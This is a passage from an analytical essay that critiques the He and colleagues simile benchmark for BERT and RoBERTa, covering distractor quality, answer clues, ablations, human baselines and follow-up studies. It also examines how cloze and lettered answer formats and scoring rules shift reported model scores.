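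He and colleagues could defend both items under a looser rule. The Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, which reproduces a 1989 list by Haladyna and Downing, allows questions to ask for the best answer instead of the correct one. "Cute" and "hot" are probably the answers most people would pick. But He and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a distractor makes the sentence illogical. A best-answer key should also be based on what most people choose, but theirs is based on the word in the original sentence (or its single-token synonym).

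Two of the seven items are doubtful, but seven are too few to establish how common the problem is, and the authors may have picked them for variety. Still, it would be odd if they had picked unusually bad ones. The majority vote of their human volunteers also missed the expected answer on some questions, possibly because of ambiguity or carelessness. An item with two good answers will usually make a capable model look worse than it is.

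### Close in meaning, but wrong

The two conditions for a distractor conflict because the closer a word is to the right answer, the more likely it is to fit the sentence too. Ren and Zhu measured this effect with general-knowledge questions. They drew candidates from two databases, WordNet and Probase, and ranked them in several ways, including by how similar their BERT representations were to that of the right answer. Three proficient English speakers then looked at 50 questions with three distractors from each method. They judged whether each distractor was wrong and, if so, rated how plausible it was from 0 to 2.

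| Source of distractors | Really wrong | Plausibility (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet, before any re-ranking | 98.7% | 1.25 |
| WordNet, ranked by BERT similarity | 89.9% | 1.23 |
| WordNet, ranked by Ren and Zhu's system | 98.7% | 1.35 |
| Probase, before any re-ranking | 99.2% | 1.26 |
| Probase, ranked by BERT similarity | 95.0% | 1.27 |
| Probase, ranked by Ren and Zhu's system | 99.3% | 1.30 |
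| Human experts | 100% | 1.41 |

Ranking distractors by BERT similarity let in more right answers without making the wrong ones more plausible. This is a concern for the simile test, which also selects distractors by a model's internal similarity. The comparison is imperfect because Ren and Zhu used questions about science, trivia and vocabulary, and He and colleagues compared whole sentences as well as words. But even a small share of distractors that fit the sentence would leave many items for the human check to catch. If 10% of distractors fit, independently of one another, 27% of items with three distractors have more than one right answer. At 5%, 14% do.

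Using fewer distractors would help. Haladyna recommends three options in total, because the fourth and fifth are usually too implausible for any student to pick. With two distractors, the 27% would fall to 19%, but random guessing would score 33% instead of 25%.

Another way to reduce the risk is to remove distractors that also fit the gap. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, a survey, mentions a method by Hill and Simha that does this using counts of short word sequences. Ren and Zhu fill in the candidate and search the web for the sentence. If the results contain a similar statement, the candidate is probably a right answer. For example, "glucose" is a right answer to "The main source of energy for your body is ___", even though the expected answer is "carbohydrate". These checks would work less well for similes. "As tiny as a button" may be rare on the web because people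 prefer the stock phrase, but that doesn't make it illogical.

Newer tests have the same trouble. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used AI judges to check twelve multiple-choice tests, and some revised versions, for 19 kinds of writing error. MMLU is a widely used collection of exam questions, and its successor MMLU-Pro has distractors written by language models to make it harder. Average accuracy for ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the share of questions flagged for having a "wrong" option that was actually right rose from 10% to 22%, and the share flagged for an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%. In one physics question the right answer is "zero", and a distractor is that the number "does not change". Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from models choosing right answers that are marked wrong. The best single judge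 reached a kappa of only 0.53 with human annotators, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Language models can't yet reliably repair flawed multiple-choice questions. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a list of the errors in questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten questions had a new error.

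### Clues in the options

Six of the seven printed items include an opposite of the right answer: guilty, idle, cold, black, quick, and both happy and glad. Opposites make safe distractors because they are close in meaning and almost always wrong, but they also give test-takers a clue. Someone who sees only the list "busy, yellow, idle, messy" can notice that two of the words are opposites and guess that one of them is the answer, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. The list for the boy and the dog gives away even more, because "happy" and "glad" mean nearly the same and so can't both be right, and "sad" is the opposite of each. Haladyna and colleagues warn against pairs or triplets of options that point to the correct choice.

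BERT and RoBERTa can't use this clue. They score each word at the gap without seeing the list, and the tester applies the list afterwards. People see all four options at once, and so does a chatbot when the tester puts them in the prompt. The same items can therefore be easier for a chatbot than for BERT for a reason that has nothing to do with similes. (Chatbots can also react to the order of the options, which BERT never sees.)

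Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer multiple-choice items from the options alone, and then to guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models found the answer but guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA the models could answer 83% of items from the options, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut, because in most cases the models had reconstructed something close to the original question.

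This reconstruction is a problem for a simile test. The options "busy" and "yellow" together suggest a bee, and a model that thinks of a bee will also think of "busy as a bee". Balepur and colleagues wouldn't call that a shortcut, since the model has worked out what the question is about. But it has done so without reading the simile, so the item tests whether the model knows a stock phrase. Distractors that describe the vehicle help catch a model that ignores the topic, but they also help a model that sees only the options to identify the vehicle.

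Models may also have seen the test items during training. The quiz half of the simile test comes from a public website, and He and colleagues published the whole dataset in 2022, so any model trained on later web text may have seen the questions with their answers. Balepur and colleagues found that exam questions written by educators have fewer writing errors than other questions but appear online more often, for example on flashcard and tutoring sites. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on questions that appear online and 75% on the rest. Across all twelve tests the average gap was only about two points, so the gap varies a lot between tests. Seeing a simile beforehand also matters less if the phrase was already common. Haladyna and colleagues recommend unfamiliar material for testing more than recall, but most of the quiz items use familiar similes.

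### RoBERTa-large on both sides of the test

He and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to choose the distractors and then tested it on them, alongside a smaller RoBERTa and two sizes of BERT. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, show which way this overlap could bias the results. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter four tests, two on inference between sentences and two on common sense. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. Then they ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions.

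The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model, but the model used for filtering lost more accuracy than the others. Its rank fell in almost every case and never rose. Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test whose questions people had written to fool RoBERTa-large, which scored well below chance on two of the three rounds.

By this reasoning, the simile test should be a little too hard for RoBERTa-large, because the distractors are the words that model represents as most similar to the right answer. The test might also be too hard for the smaller RoBERTa, which is a separate network but was trained on the same kind of text. Any lead RoBERTa-large has over BERT on these items is therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

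The effect is probably weaker than in Phang et al.'s experiments, because He et al. didn't remove items that RoBERTa-large answered correctly. They only preferred distractors with similar internal representations, which don't necessarily have similar probabilities. For example, "hot" and "cold" may have similar representations because they appear in the same kinds of sentences, but the model may still give "cold" a very low probability before "as a burning ember".

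Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filter models left a larger share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Selecting the closest distractors carries the same risk, since people may also accept a word that RoBERTa-large barely distinguishes from the right answer. To measure both problems, a researcher could choose the distractors again with a model that isn't in the comparison, ask a larger group of people to answer the new items, and check whether the models' ranking stays the same.

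## What models scored on the simile test and which words they used

He and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large size, without any extra training. For comparison, they ran four older methods that use only word associations. One of these, ConScore, represents words in a space where those with similar uses are close together, and gives a higher score to a property that is close to both the topic and the vehicle and roughly the same distance from each. The other three are the systems of Xiao, Qadir and Bar and their colleagues.

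| Percentage correct | Corpus sentences (775) | Quiz sentences (858) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 |
| ConScore | 27.48 | 34.85 |
| Xiao and colleagues' system | 27.74 | 47.44 |
| Qadir and colleagues' system | 28.27 | 47.90 |
| Bar and colleagues' system | 30.97 | 53.85 |
| BERT-base | 64.13 | 74.36 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.55 | 82.87 |
| BERT-large | 72.39 | 83.22 |
| RoBERTa-large | 78.97 | 87.41 |
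| People | 87.60 | 93.60 |

On the corpus sentences, the older methods barely beat guessing. Random guessing on all 775 questions would score between 22% and 28% about 95% of the time, and two of the four methods fall in that range. The test is unusually hard for these methods because many distractors are words that often appear with the topic, the vehicle or the verb, and a method based on word association will often pick them. The gap between 31% and 64% therefore exaggerates BERT's advantage. On the free blank, Bar's system and BERT were much closer.

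Every system, like the human participants, did better on the quizzes than on the corpus half. He et al. attribute this to the more varied sentences in the corpus half. The quizzes also contain more stock phrases, which a model may have memorized.

### The human score

The human figures come from 250 randomly chosen questions in each half. He and colleagues write that they sampled 250 questions "from both datasets", which could mean 250 in all, or 125 per half, but a score of 87.60% is exactly 219 correct answers out of 250 and would be 109.5 out of 125. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer counted. When all three chose differently, they had to agree on one answer.

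A sample of 250 leaves some uncertainty, and the usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error is 4.1 points for the corpus sentences (p = 0.876, n = 250) and 3.0 points for the quizzes. RoBERTa-large trails people by 8.6 points on the corpus sentences and 6.2 on the quizzes. Both gaps are larger than the margins, so chance differences in which questions were chosen don't explain them.

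The majority vote explains more of the gap. Suppose each person is right with probability p, the three make their mistakes independently, and two wrong people always outvote a right one. Then the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For the majority to score 87.6%, each person needs to score only about 78%, and for 93.6%, about 85%. RoBERTa-large scored 79% and 87%, so it may have done about as well as one typical person. But people tend to miss the same ambiguous items, so their individual scores were probably higher than the formula suggests. He and colleagues don't report the individual scores.

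The people also had some help. They first practised on 50 examples, and unlike BERT and RoBERTa they saw the list of options.

### Where the 8.58 points come from

He and colleagues also tried to improve the models and report a gain of 8.58% on the test, the largest of eight results. The new idea in their method accounts for about a tenth of that gain.

One of the method's two parts is ordinary fine-tuning on similar examples. He and colleagues searched the e-books of Project Gutenberg for sentences with a noun, an "as ... as" phrase and another noun. They found 4,510, hid the adjective in each, and trained the models to recover it. Software labelled the parts of these sentences and nobody checked them, so some are probably literal comparisons.

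The other ingredient is an extra training goal, borrowed from a method called TransE for representing databases of facts. TransE stores each thing and each relation as a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists until "Paris" plus "capital of" comes out close to "France". He and colleagues treat the property of a simile as the relation between topic and vehicle:

total loss = α × MSE(E_topic + E_property, E_vehicle) + ordinary loss

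Each E is the model's internal list of numbers for that word, and MSE is the average squared difference between two lists. Training minimizes the loss, so in the snail sentence it pushes the sum of the lists for "lady" and "slow" towards the list for "snail". The weight α sets how much this goal counts relative to the ordinary goal of guessing the hidden word.

| Model and items | As it comes | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra goal |
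|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, corpus | 64.13 | 67.74 | 69.25 |
| BERT-base, quizzes | 74.36 | 82.05 | 82.94 |
| BERT-large, corpus | 72.39 | 73.85 | 74.07 |
| BERT-large, quizzes | 83.22 | 84.58 | 85.94 |
| RoBERTa-base, corpus | 69.55 | 70.58 | 71.74 |
| RoBERTa-base, quizzes | 82.87 | 84.69 | 84.89 |
| RoBERTa-large, corpus | 78.97 | 78.97 | 78.97 |
| RoBERTa-large, quizzes | 87.41 | 88.97 | 89.40 |

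The weakest model gained 8.58 points on the easier half, rising from 74.36 to 82.94. Ordinary fine-tuning added 7.69 of those points and the extra goal added 0.89, which is seven or eight questions out of 858. Across all eight rows, the extra goal added between 0 and 1.51 points, 0.72 on average. Fine-tuning and the extra goal together added 3.0 points on average.

RoBERTa-large scores 78.97 on the corpus sentences in every column, and again with two more elaborate versions of the extra goal that He and colleagues tried. This is odd because each figure is an average over three training runs, and ten passes through thousands of sentences should have changed at least a few answers. The most likely explanation is that the researchers kept the best version from each run, and that for this model the best version was the one they started with. They describe no separate set of items for making such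 choices, or for choosing among the three values of α they tried. If they used the test items for this, all the fine-tuned scores are slightly too high.

He and colleagues also examined why the extra training goal helps. After training with it, BERT-base's internal representations of topic, property and vehicle were generally closer together than after ordinary fine-tuning. But the goal directly rewards something very similar, so the finding mostly confirms that the training worked as intended.

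He and colleagues then tested the models on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. RoBERTa-large rose from 88.84% to 90.21%, a gain of 1.37 points, of which 0.24 came from ordinary fine-tuning on similes. The test set has about 1,000 reviews, so the gain is about 14 reviews, and the margin of error on a score of 90% is almost 2 points. All four models improved by at least 0.67 points, so there is probably a small effect. It is unclear whether the effect has anything to do with similes, because the paper doesn't report how many of the reviews contain one, and practice at predicting adjectives could help with reviews in general.

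### Hiding one part at a time

He and colleagues hid each part of the similes in turn and ran the original models again to find out which words the models relied on. This is a partial-input test, a control that removes something the task should need and checks how far the score falls. They replaced the hidden part with the marker that models use for an unknown word, shown here as "(unknown)", except for the verb, which they replaced with "is" or another form of "be". As a baseline, they hid one word at random.

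Their example is about a man called Johan, who runs to the toilet after eating spicy gravy. The scores are for RoBERTa-large.

| What they changed | What the model sees | Corpus | Quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Johan runs as ___ as a deer to the toilet | 78.97 | 87.41 |
| Verb | Johan is as ___ as a deer to the toilet | 77.55 | 86.60 |
| Random word | Johan runs as ___ as a deer (unknown) the toilet | 77.72 | 85.12 |
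| Topic | (unknown) runs as ___ as a deer to the toilet | 76.90 | 83.80 |
| Vehicle | Johan runs as ___ as (unknown) to the toilet | 69.68 | 74.24 |
| Comparator | Johan runs (unknown) ___ (unknown) a deer to the toilet | 54.97 | 60.84 |

The vehicle row matters most for judging whether these scores show understanding. Without the vehicle there is no comparison to interpret, since nobody can say what Johan has in common with an unknown thing. RoBERTa-large still got 69.68% right on the corpus sentences and 74.24% on the quizzes. Its margin over random guessing on the corpus sentences fell from 53.97 points to 44.68, so it kept 83% of the margin. It kept 79% on the quizzes, and the other three models kept between 68% and 81%.

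In some items, the right answer can be guessed without the vehicle. A man who runs to the toilet after spicy gravy is going fast, whether or not the sentence compares him to a deer. The items that He and colleagues print as examples are similar. When the vehicle is hidden, "cute" is still the best guess for a new baby brother, "slow" for an old man who walks, and "innocent" for a client. Distractors that describe the vehicle, such as "tiny" for the button or "yellow" for the bee, also become easier to reject.

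Hiding the vehicle reduced RoBERTa-large's correct answers by a net 72 on the corpus sentences and 113 on the quizzes, far more than hiding a random word did. The vehicle was also a better clue than the topic for all four models on both halves of the test, as Ortony's account of salience predicts. This comparison slightly overstates the support for the theory, because many topics are names or pronouns, and a name like "Johan" gives a reader almost no information about speed. Hiding the topic lowered RoBERTa-large's score by only about one point more than hiding a random word did.

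The small effect of the verb means very little, because five of the seven printed items already use "is" or "was", and swapping in a form of "be" changes nothing in those items.

### Why the comparator costs so much

Hiding "as ... as" lowered scores the most. RoBERTa-large fell 24 points on the corpus sentences and 27 on the quizzes, and the other models fell between 18 and 28. According to He and colleagues, this is because the models can't recognise a simile without an obvious signal.

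*Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?*, a 2026 study of GPT-4, gives some independent support to the idea that such signals matter. It found that the model reliably spotted similes marked by words such as "like" or "as" but did much worse at interpreting rhetorical devices without those cues. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and explaining poems is a very different task from filling in a blank.

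The rival explanation is that the edit removes the grammatical cues around the gap. The two words nearest the blank are the strongest clue to what kind of word belongs there. Without them, "Johan runs (unknown) ___ (unknown) a deer" could just as well continue with "away" or "past", so the model has little basis for predicting an adjective. Losing those two words would also lower the score on a sentence that contained no comparison. The vehicle edit does much less damage because "as ___ as" still indicates an adjective or adverb.

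An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the comparison and keeping the sentence grammatical, as in "Johan runs ___ past a deer". If the score stayed high, that would mean the broken grammar caused the earlier drop, and if it fell as far as before, that would mean the missing comparison did. He and colleagues didn't run this control or several others.

The most useful follow-up would be to have people answer with the vehicle hidden. If people also got 70% right, the answers could be guessed from the rest of the item, and a high score would be weak evidence that a person or a model can compare things. If people got 40%, the models would be using some cue that people don't, perhaps how common each option is. Hiding both the topic and the vehicle would show how much the rest of the sentence contributes. The experiment covers only models that weren't fine-tuned, so it can't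 show whether fine-tuning taught them to use the vehicle more or just to guess better from everything else.

Colour was the easiest of the seven categories. He and colleagues suggest this is because many objects have one typical colour, which a model can supply without any context. Models did worse on character traits such as "brave", time words such as "ancient" and passing states such as "busy", where the context matters more. If this explanation is right, accuracy should also fall most on colour items when the vehicle is hidden, because "white" is hard to guess without the word "ghost". He and colleagues don't break down the word-hiding results by category, so this remains a prediction.

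### A database that ignores the topic

He, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *MAPS-KB*, a database of 4.3 million combinations of topic, property and vehicle, from 70 gigabytes of text. They collected sentences with "like", trained classifiers to remove the literal ones, and used grammar rules to find the topic and the vehicle. Most of these similes are open, meaning they don't state the property, so the researchers used two models to supply it. COMET, which generates everyday facts, proposed typical properties of the vehicle. RoBERTa-large filled the gap in rewritten sentences, so that "He raved like a madman" became "He raved as ___ as a madman".

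Each combination has a count N, the number of sentences that support it, and a plausibility P, which combines the models' confidence S in each of those sentences:

P = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × ... × (1 − Sₙ)

Two sentences with confidence 0.6 and 0.5 give a plausibility (P) of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. Typicality is a property's N × P divided by the total N × P of all properties recorded for the same topic and vehicle. To interpret a new simile, the researchers multiply typicality, N and P for every entry with the simile's vehicle, then add up the products for each candidate property. The entry "he, crazy, madman" has a typicality of 0.100, a count (N) of 462 and a plausibility of 1.0, so it adds 46.2 to the score of "crazy" for any simile that uses "madman" as its vehicle.

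The researchers say they left the topic of the new simile out of this sum because the property and vehicle are more strongly linked to each other than to the topic, and because even 4.3 million entries don't cover every topic in the tests.

The method ranked possible properties for the same corpus and quiz sentences without being given options. The expected property was among its first five guesses for 52.0% of quiz items and 31.8% of corpus items. The BERT method of Chen and colleagues reached 44.0% and 27.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the database partly consists of guesses by RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, pooled over half a million sentences. The database entries are also noisy. Two people judged 500 combinations that occurred more than once and accepted 71% of them.

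A lookup that doesn't use the topic did better than a language model given both the topic and the vehicle. A model that isn't given the vehicle gets about 70% of the multiple-choice versions right. It seems that many of these items can be answered either without the topic or without the vehicle, so a model doesn't need to combine the two.

### The same test on Reddit

Two follow-ups in 2023 extended the test to online conversations, where similes are messier. In *Exploring Accurate and Generic Simile Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Ma and Shao (2023) trained a single BERT-base model to recognise similes, supply the property and supply the vehicle, and gave it a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The model chose the right property for 81.01% of He and colleagues' items.

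Zhou and colleagues list all 1,633 items as their test set, but they report 74.36% for BERT-base without fine-tuning, which is exactly its score on the quiz half. Its score over both halves would be about 69.5%. Their 81.01% is therefore almost certainly a quiz score too. He and colleagues had already reached 82.05% on the quiz half with ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra tasks and the grammar didn't clearly help.

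Zhou and colleagues also tested models on 486 similes from three-turn Reddit conversations. BERT-base without further training got 59.05% right and their own model got 66.42%, both about 15 points lower than on He and colleagues' items. The scores may be lower because the Reddit sentences are longer and less tidy, or because Zhou and colleagues drew their distractors from ConceptNet instead of selecting them by similarity, as the earlier test did.

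Their model also learned to recognise similes, and its accuracy fell more steeply on this task, from 79.05% on sentences adapted from He and colleagues' data to 54.13% on the Reddit conversations. Calling every conversation a simile would have scored 50.8%. The training method probably explains much of the drop. Zhou and colleagues made literal examples by replacing the topic with a word close in meaning to the vehicle, as in "a stone is as hard as a rock". A model can tell these sentences from similes by checking whether the two nouns mean nearly the same thing, but this helps little on Reddit, where literal comparisons take many other forms.

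Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *I run as fast as a rabbit, can you?*, collected 19,565 conversations in English and Chinese, of which 9,091 contain a simile. In almost half of the English similes the topic is in an earlier turn. In one example, a speaker points out a fireman, the other remarks on how strong he is, and the first agrees that he is "strong as a bull". The multiple-choice test covers 450 of the English examples. BERT-large chose the right property in 56.03% of them, and a version trained on He and colleagues' data in 58.04%, a difference of nine questions. (There is no Chinese version of this test, because the Chinese data don't have the property marked.)

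The two studies got very different results for the BERT that Chen and colleagues trained on adjectives and nouns. It scored 65.21% in Zhou and colleagues' test, ahead of ordinary BERT-base, but 46.21% in Ma and colleagues' test, ten points behind ordinary BERT-large. Both tests use Reddit conversations, and the papers share two authors. The biggest difference is in the scoring. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as right if the model ranked it above the three distractors. Ma and colleagues used a separate program to turn the model's predicted words and the four options into lists of numbers, then picked the option closest to the prediction. Their score therefore also depends on which words that program gives similar numbers.

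### Newer models and other languages

Scores for the models of 2025 and 2026 on He and colleagues' items are hard to find. *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models* (Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest substitute, a two-choice test given to that year's chatbots. The model reads a phrase such as "The test is as easy as rocket science" and decides whether the test is easy or hard. Guessing scores 50%. The test has 200 items in each of eight languages. The researchers created the Persian items and took the rest from an existing collection. The table shows the percentage correct when the models saw one worked example and reasoned step by step before answering.

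| Language | Qwen2 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.3 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Indonesian | 91.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 91.1 |
| Persian | 86.4 | 92.6 | 83.0 | 89.8 |
| Hindi | 63.8 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 68.5 |
| Swahili | 59.6 | 68.1 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Javanese | 65.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| Sundanese | 56.8 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| Kannada | 51.4 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 57.6 |

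In 2024, models already scored close to the maximum in English. In Kannada, a language of southern India, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 200 items, a score needs to be at least about 57% to be reliably distinguished from chance.

The low scores may reflect difficulty with the languages more than with understanding similes. When Khoshtab and colleagues translated the items into English, the older GPT-3.5's score rose from 53.0% to 70.5% on Kannada and from 71.4% to 81.8% on Swahili. Some items may also be faulty, since native speakers didn't verify the data for the less widely used languages.

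The Persian items have a different weakness. GPT-4o wrote them, and three native speakers then corrected them. Test makers increasingly work like this, and *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which tests programs that draw pictures from text, also used language models to select its similes. A pipeline produced 9,108 candidates, language models scored them, and the researchers kept the 1,576 with the top score. When three people rated a sample of 100 sentences, the kept group had the highest average, but the differences among all five quality groups weren't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Selecting similes this way favours those that language models already interpret well, which could make a test too easy for them.

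The closest evidence for 2026 models concerns analogies. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports scores of 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and 0.91 for Claude Opus on rhetorical analogies. Open-source models did worse when asked directly, but classifiers trained on their internal representations did about as well as the two commercial models. Analogies between whole stories were harder, and the commercial models reached only 0.82 on them.

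Today's best models would very probably match or beat the human scores on He and colleagues' items. The test has been public since 2022, and Qwen2 got 94% on English similes two years ago, though on an easier two-choice test. Many of the remaining mistakes would then come from items like the baby brother and the button, where the answer key is debatable.

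## How answer formats and scoring rules change results

BERT ranked four words for a gap without being given them as a list, but a chatbot is usually given the options in its prompt and outputs one. Old and new scores on the same questions can therefore differ because of the procedure as well as the model. Changing the procedure alone can move a score by more than 20 points. Most of the evidence comes from science and exam questions, with less from figurative language.

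### The two meanings of "cloze"

In Wilson Taylor's sense, a cloze test hides a word and the reader supplies it. People who evaluate left-to-right models also use "cloze" for a way of answering multiple-choice questions. The tester gives the model the question without the options, computes the probability of each option's text as a continuation, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) compare this with what they call multiple-choice prompting, where the prompt contains the question and all the options, each with a letter, and the tester compares only the probabilities of the letters.

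Both procedures work on He and colleagues' item "The old man walks as ___ as a tortoise". The original options are all single tokens, so suppose instead that they are "unhurried", "quick", "youthful" and "little", with "unhurried" as the right answer. For the cloze procedure, the tester writes out the sentence with its gap, adds "Which word fills the gap? Answer:" and tries each option in turn. This puts "tortoise" before the answer, so a left-to-right model can use it.

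The probability of a word in several pieces is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so long words tend to score lower. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the nth root of the probability of an option with n pieces. Dividing the log probability by n gives the same ranking. The probabilities below are invented.

| Option | Probability of each piece | Product | After length normalisation |
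|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| little | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| unhurried | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.208 |
| youthful | 0.004 × 0.9 | 0.0036 | 0.060 |

The plain product selects "quick", and length normalisation selects "unhurried". Length normalisation also raises "youthful" from last place to second, even though it doesn't fit an old man, because the second half of the word is easy to predict from the first. Some testers instead divide the log probability by the number of letters, which here also selects "unhurried" but ranks "quick" ahead of "youthful". A published cloze score therefore depends on which rule the tester used.

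In the letter procedure, the prompt lists "A. quick, B. unhurried, C. youthful, D. little" and ends with "Answer:". The tester reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The length of the options no longer matters, and the model can compare them with one another, but it must also connect its answer to the right letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) illustrates this with the question "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" A model may be able to answer "yellow" and still fail to produce the letter beside it.

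Robinson and colleagues use the term "symbol binding" for the ability to link each answer option to its letter. They asked GPT-3 what greenhouses are great for, and it chose A, which was pizza. When they reordered the list so that A was French beans, it chose A again. To measure this ability, they gave several models 100 four-option science questions in all 24 possible orders and recorded how often each model chose its most frequent answer to each question. GPT-2 scored close to 25%, the baseline for a model that can't link letters to answers. Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code, was far more consistent.

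### Synonyms that split the probability

"Unhurried" has a second disadvantage in the cloze procedure. The model gives most of the probability to "slow", which means nearly the same thing but isn't one of the options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. In its example, the question is what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "whirlpool bath", "coffee cup", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", and then "puddle" can beat "whirlpool bath" even though "bathtub" is a correct answer.

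Their correction compares each option's probability after the question with its probability in a neutral frame, a short prompt that suggests the kind of answer but leaves out the question:

score(option) = log P(option | question) − log P(option | neutral frame)

For the tortoise item, the neutral frame could be just "Which word fills the gap? Answer:". These numbers are also invented, and the second column repeats the products from the previous table.

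| Option | P after the question | P in the neutral frame | Ratio | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unhurried | 0.009 | 0.00003 | 300 | 5.70 |
| quick | 0.030 | 0.003 | 10 | 2.30 |
| youthful | 0.0036 | 0.0009 | 4 | 1.39 |
| little | 0.010 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.69 |

"Unhurried" is a rare word, but the simile makes it 300 times more likely, so it clearly scores highest. The choice of frame matters because a frame that kept the old man but dropped the tortoise would show how much the vehicle adds, which is what a simile test should measure.

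Holtzman and colleagues tried the correction on 16 sets of questions, none of them about figurative language. With the largest GPT-3, it scored best or tied for best on 10 of the 16. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, accuracy was 33.2% with plain probabilities, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with the correction. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a short text, the correction did worst, with 53.5% against 77.2% for length normalisation. They think the correction removes a useful clue there, because many of the wrong answers sound unnatural in themselves.

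Holtzman and colleagues also tested whether competition between synonyms made plain probabilities less accurate. They took questions about causes and effects, such as why a bar closed, and reversed them so that the model had to predict the same words ("the bar closed") after each possible cause. Synonyms can't compete if there is only one text to predict. The researchers conclude that plain probabilities do better this way, but their results are mixed. Across eight model sizes, accuracy rose for four, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, which went from 85.2% to 83.6%. They suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which would hide some of the gain.

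A reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), gives a condition under which competition can't matter. If the words outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options, no regrouping of synonyms can change the winner. In the tortoise example, the outside words have about 0.95 and the gap is 0.02, so competition could easily decide the answer. It couldn't if the top two options had 0.60 and 0.20 and the outside words only 0.05. Competition is also why fixed options only partly solve the problem of several right answers. They stop the tester from marking "slow" wrong, but in the cloze procedure "slow" still takes probability from the listed word.

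### One model, two formats

Robinson and colleagues compared the two procedures on 20 sets of questions, including Fig-QA, a test of figurative language. Each Fig-QA item has two options. For "The chihuahua believes it is a wolf", the options are that the small dog thinks it is undefeatable and that it always stays on your lap. The table shows the percentage of items Codex got right, by number of worked examples in the prompt.

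| Procedure | No examples | One example | 99 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, plain probability | 73.2 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Cloze, length normalisation | 74.0 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| Cloze, neutral frame | 79.6 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Letters | 84.7 | 86.7 | 94.0 |
| Letters, with the right answer moved | 81.8 | 86.0 | 92.5 |

With 99 examples, Codex gets 21% of the items wrong under one procedure and 6% under the other, so the first figure alone would make it look much worse at metaphors. With no examples, the neutral frame adds 6.4 points, probably in part because plain probabilities favour whichever option was likelier before the model read the metaphor.

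Having models answer with an option's letter may help less with similes than with Fig-QA, whose options are whole sentences. Robinson and colleagues found four sets of questions on which cloze did better than letters, and three of them tend to have short answers, often a single word. On riddles, cloze reached 91.3% and letters 83.9%. The properties in He and colleagues' simile test are also single words. Short answers don't guarantee that cloze will do better, though, since letters did better on CommonsenseQA, where most answers are short.

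The cloze procedure is also sensitive to how the options look, because odd capitalization makes a text less probable without making it a worse answer. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the case of letters in the options, Codex's neutral-frame score on OpenBookQA fell from 65.2% to 49.6%, while its score when answering by letter fell only from 82.4% to 79.8%.

In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran 15 models on ten general tests, using both cloze and lettered multiple-choice formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% with cloze and 93.7% with letters. The eight weakest models showed the opposite pattern, scoring close to chance with letters and clearly above it with cloze. During OLMo 7B's training, its score on the letter version of MMLU stayed near chance until about 400 billion tokens,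 although its cloze score had started rising earlier. Published ARC-Challenge scores for Mistral 7B range from 54.9% to 78.6%, and the highest comes from the letter format.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing what models know about language. Asking a model to judge a sentence generally gave worse results than reading the model's probabilities directly. The tests covered general linguistic knowledge and models of that time. A wrong answer to a prompt therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Testers often can't make this comparison for commercial models because the companies limit access to the probabilities.

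### Option order and letters

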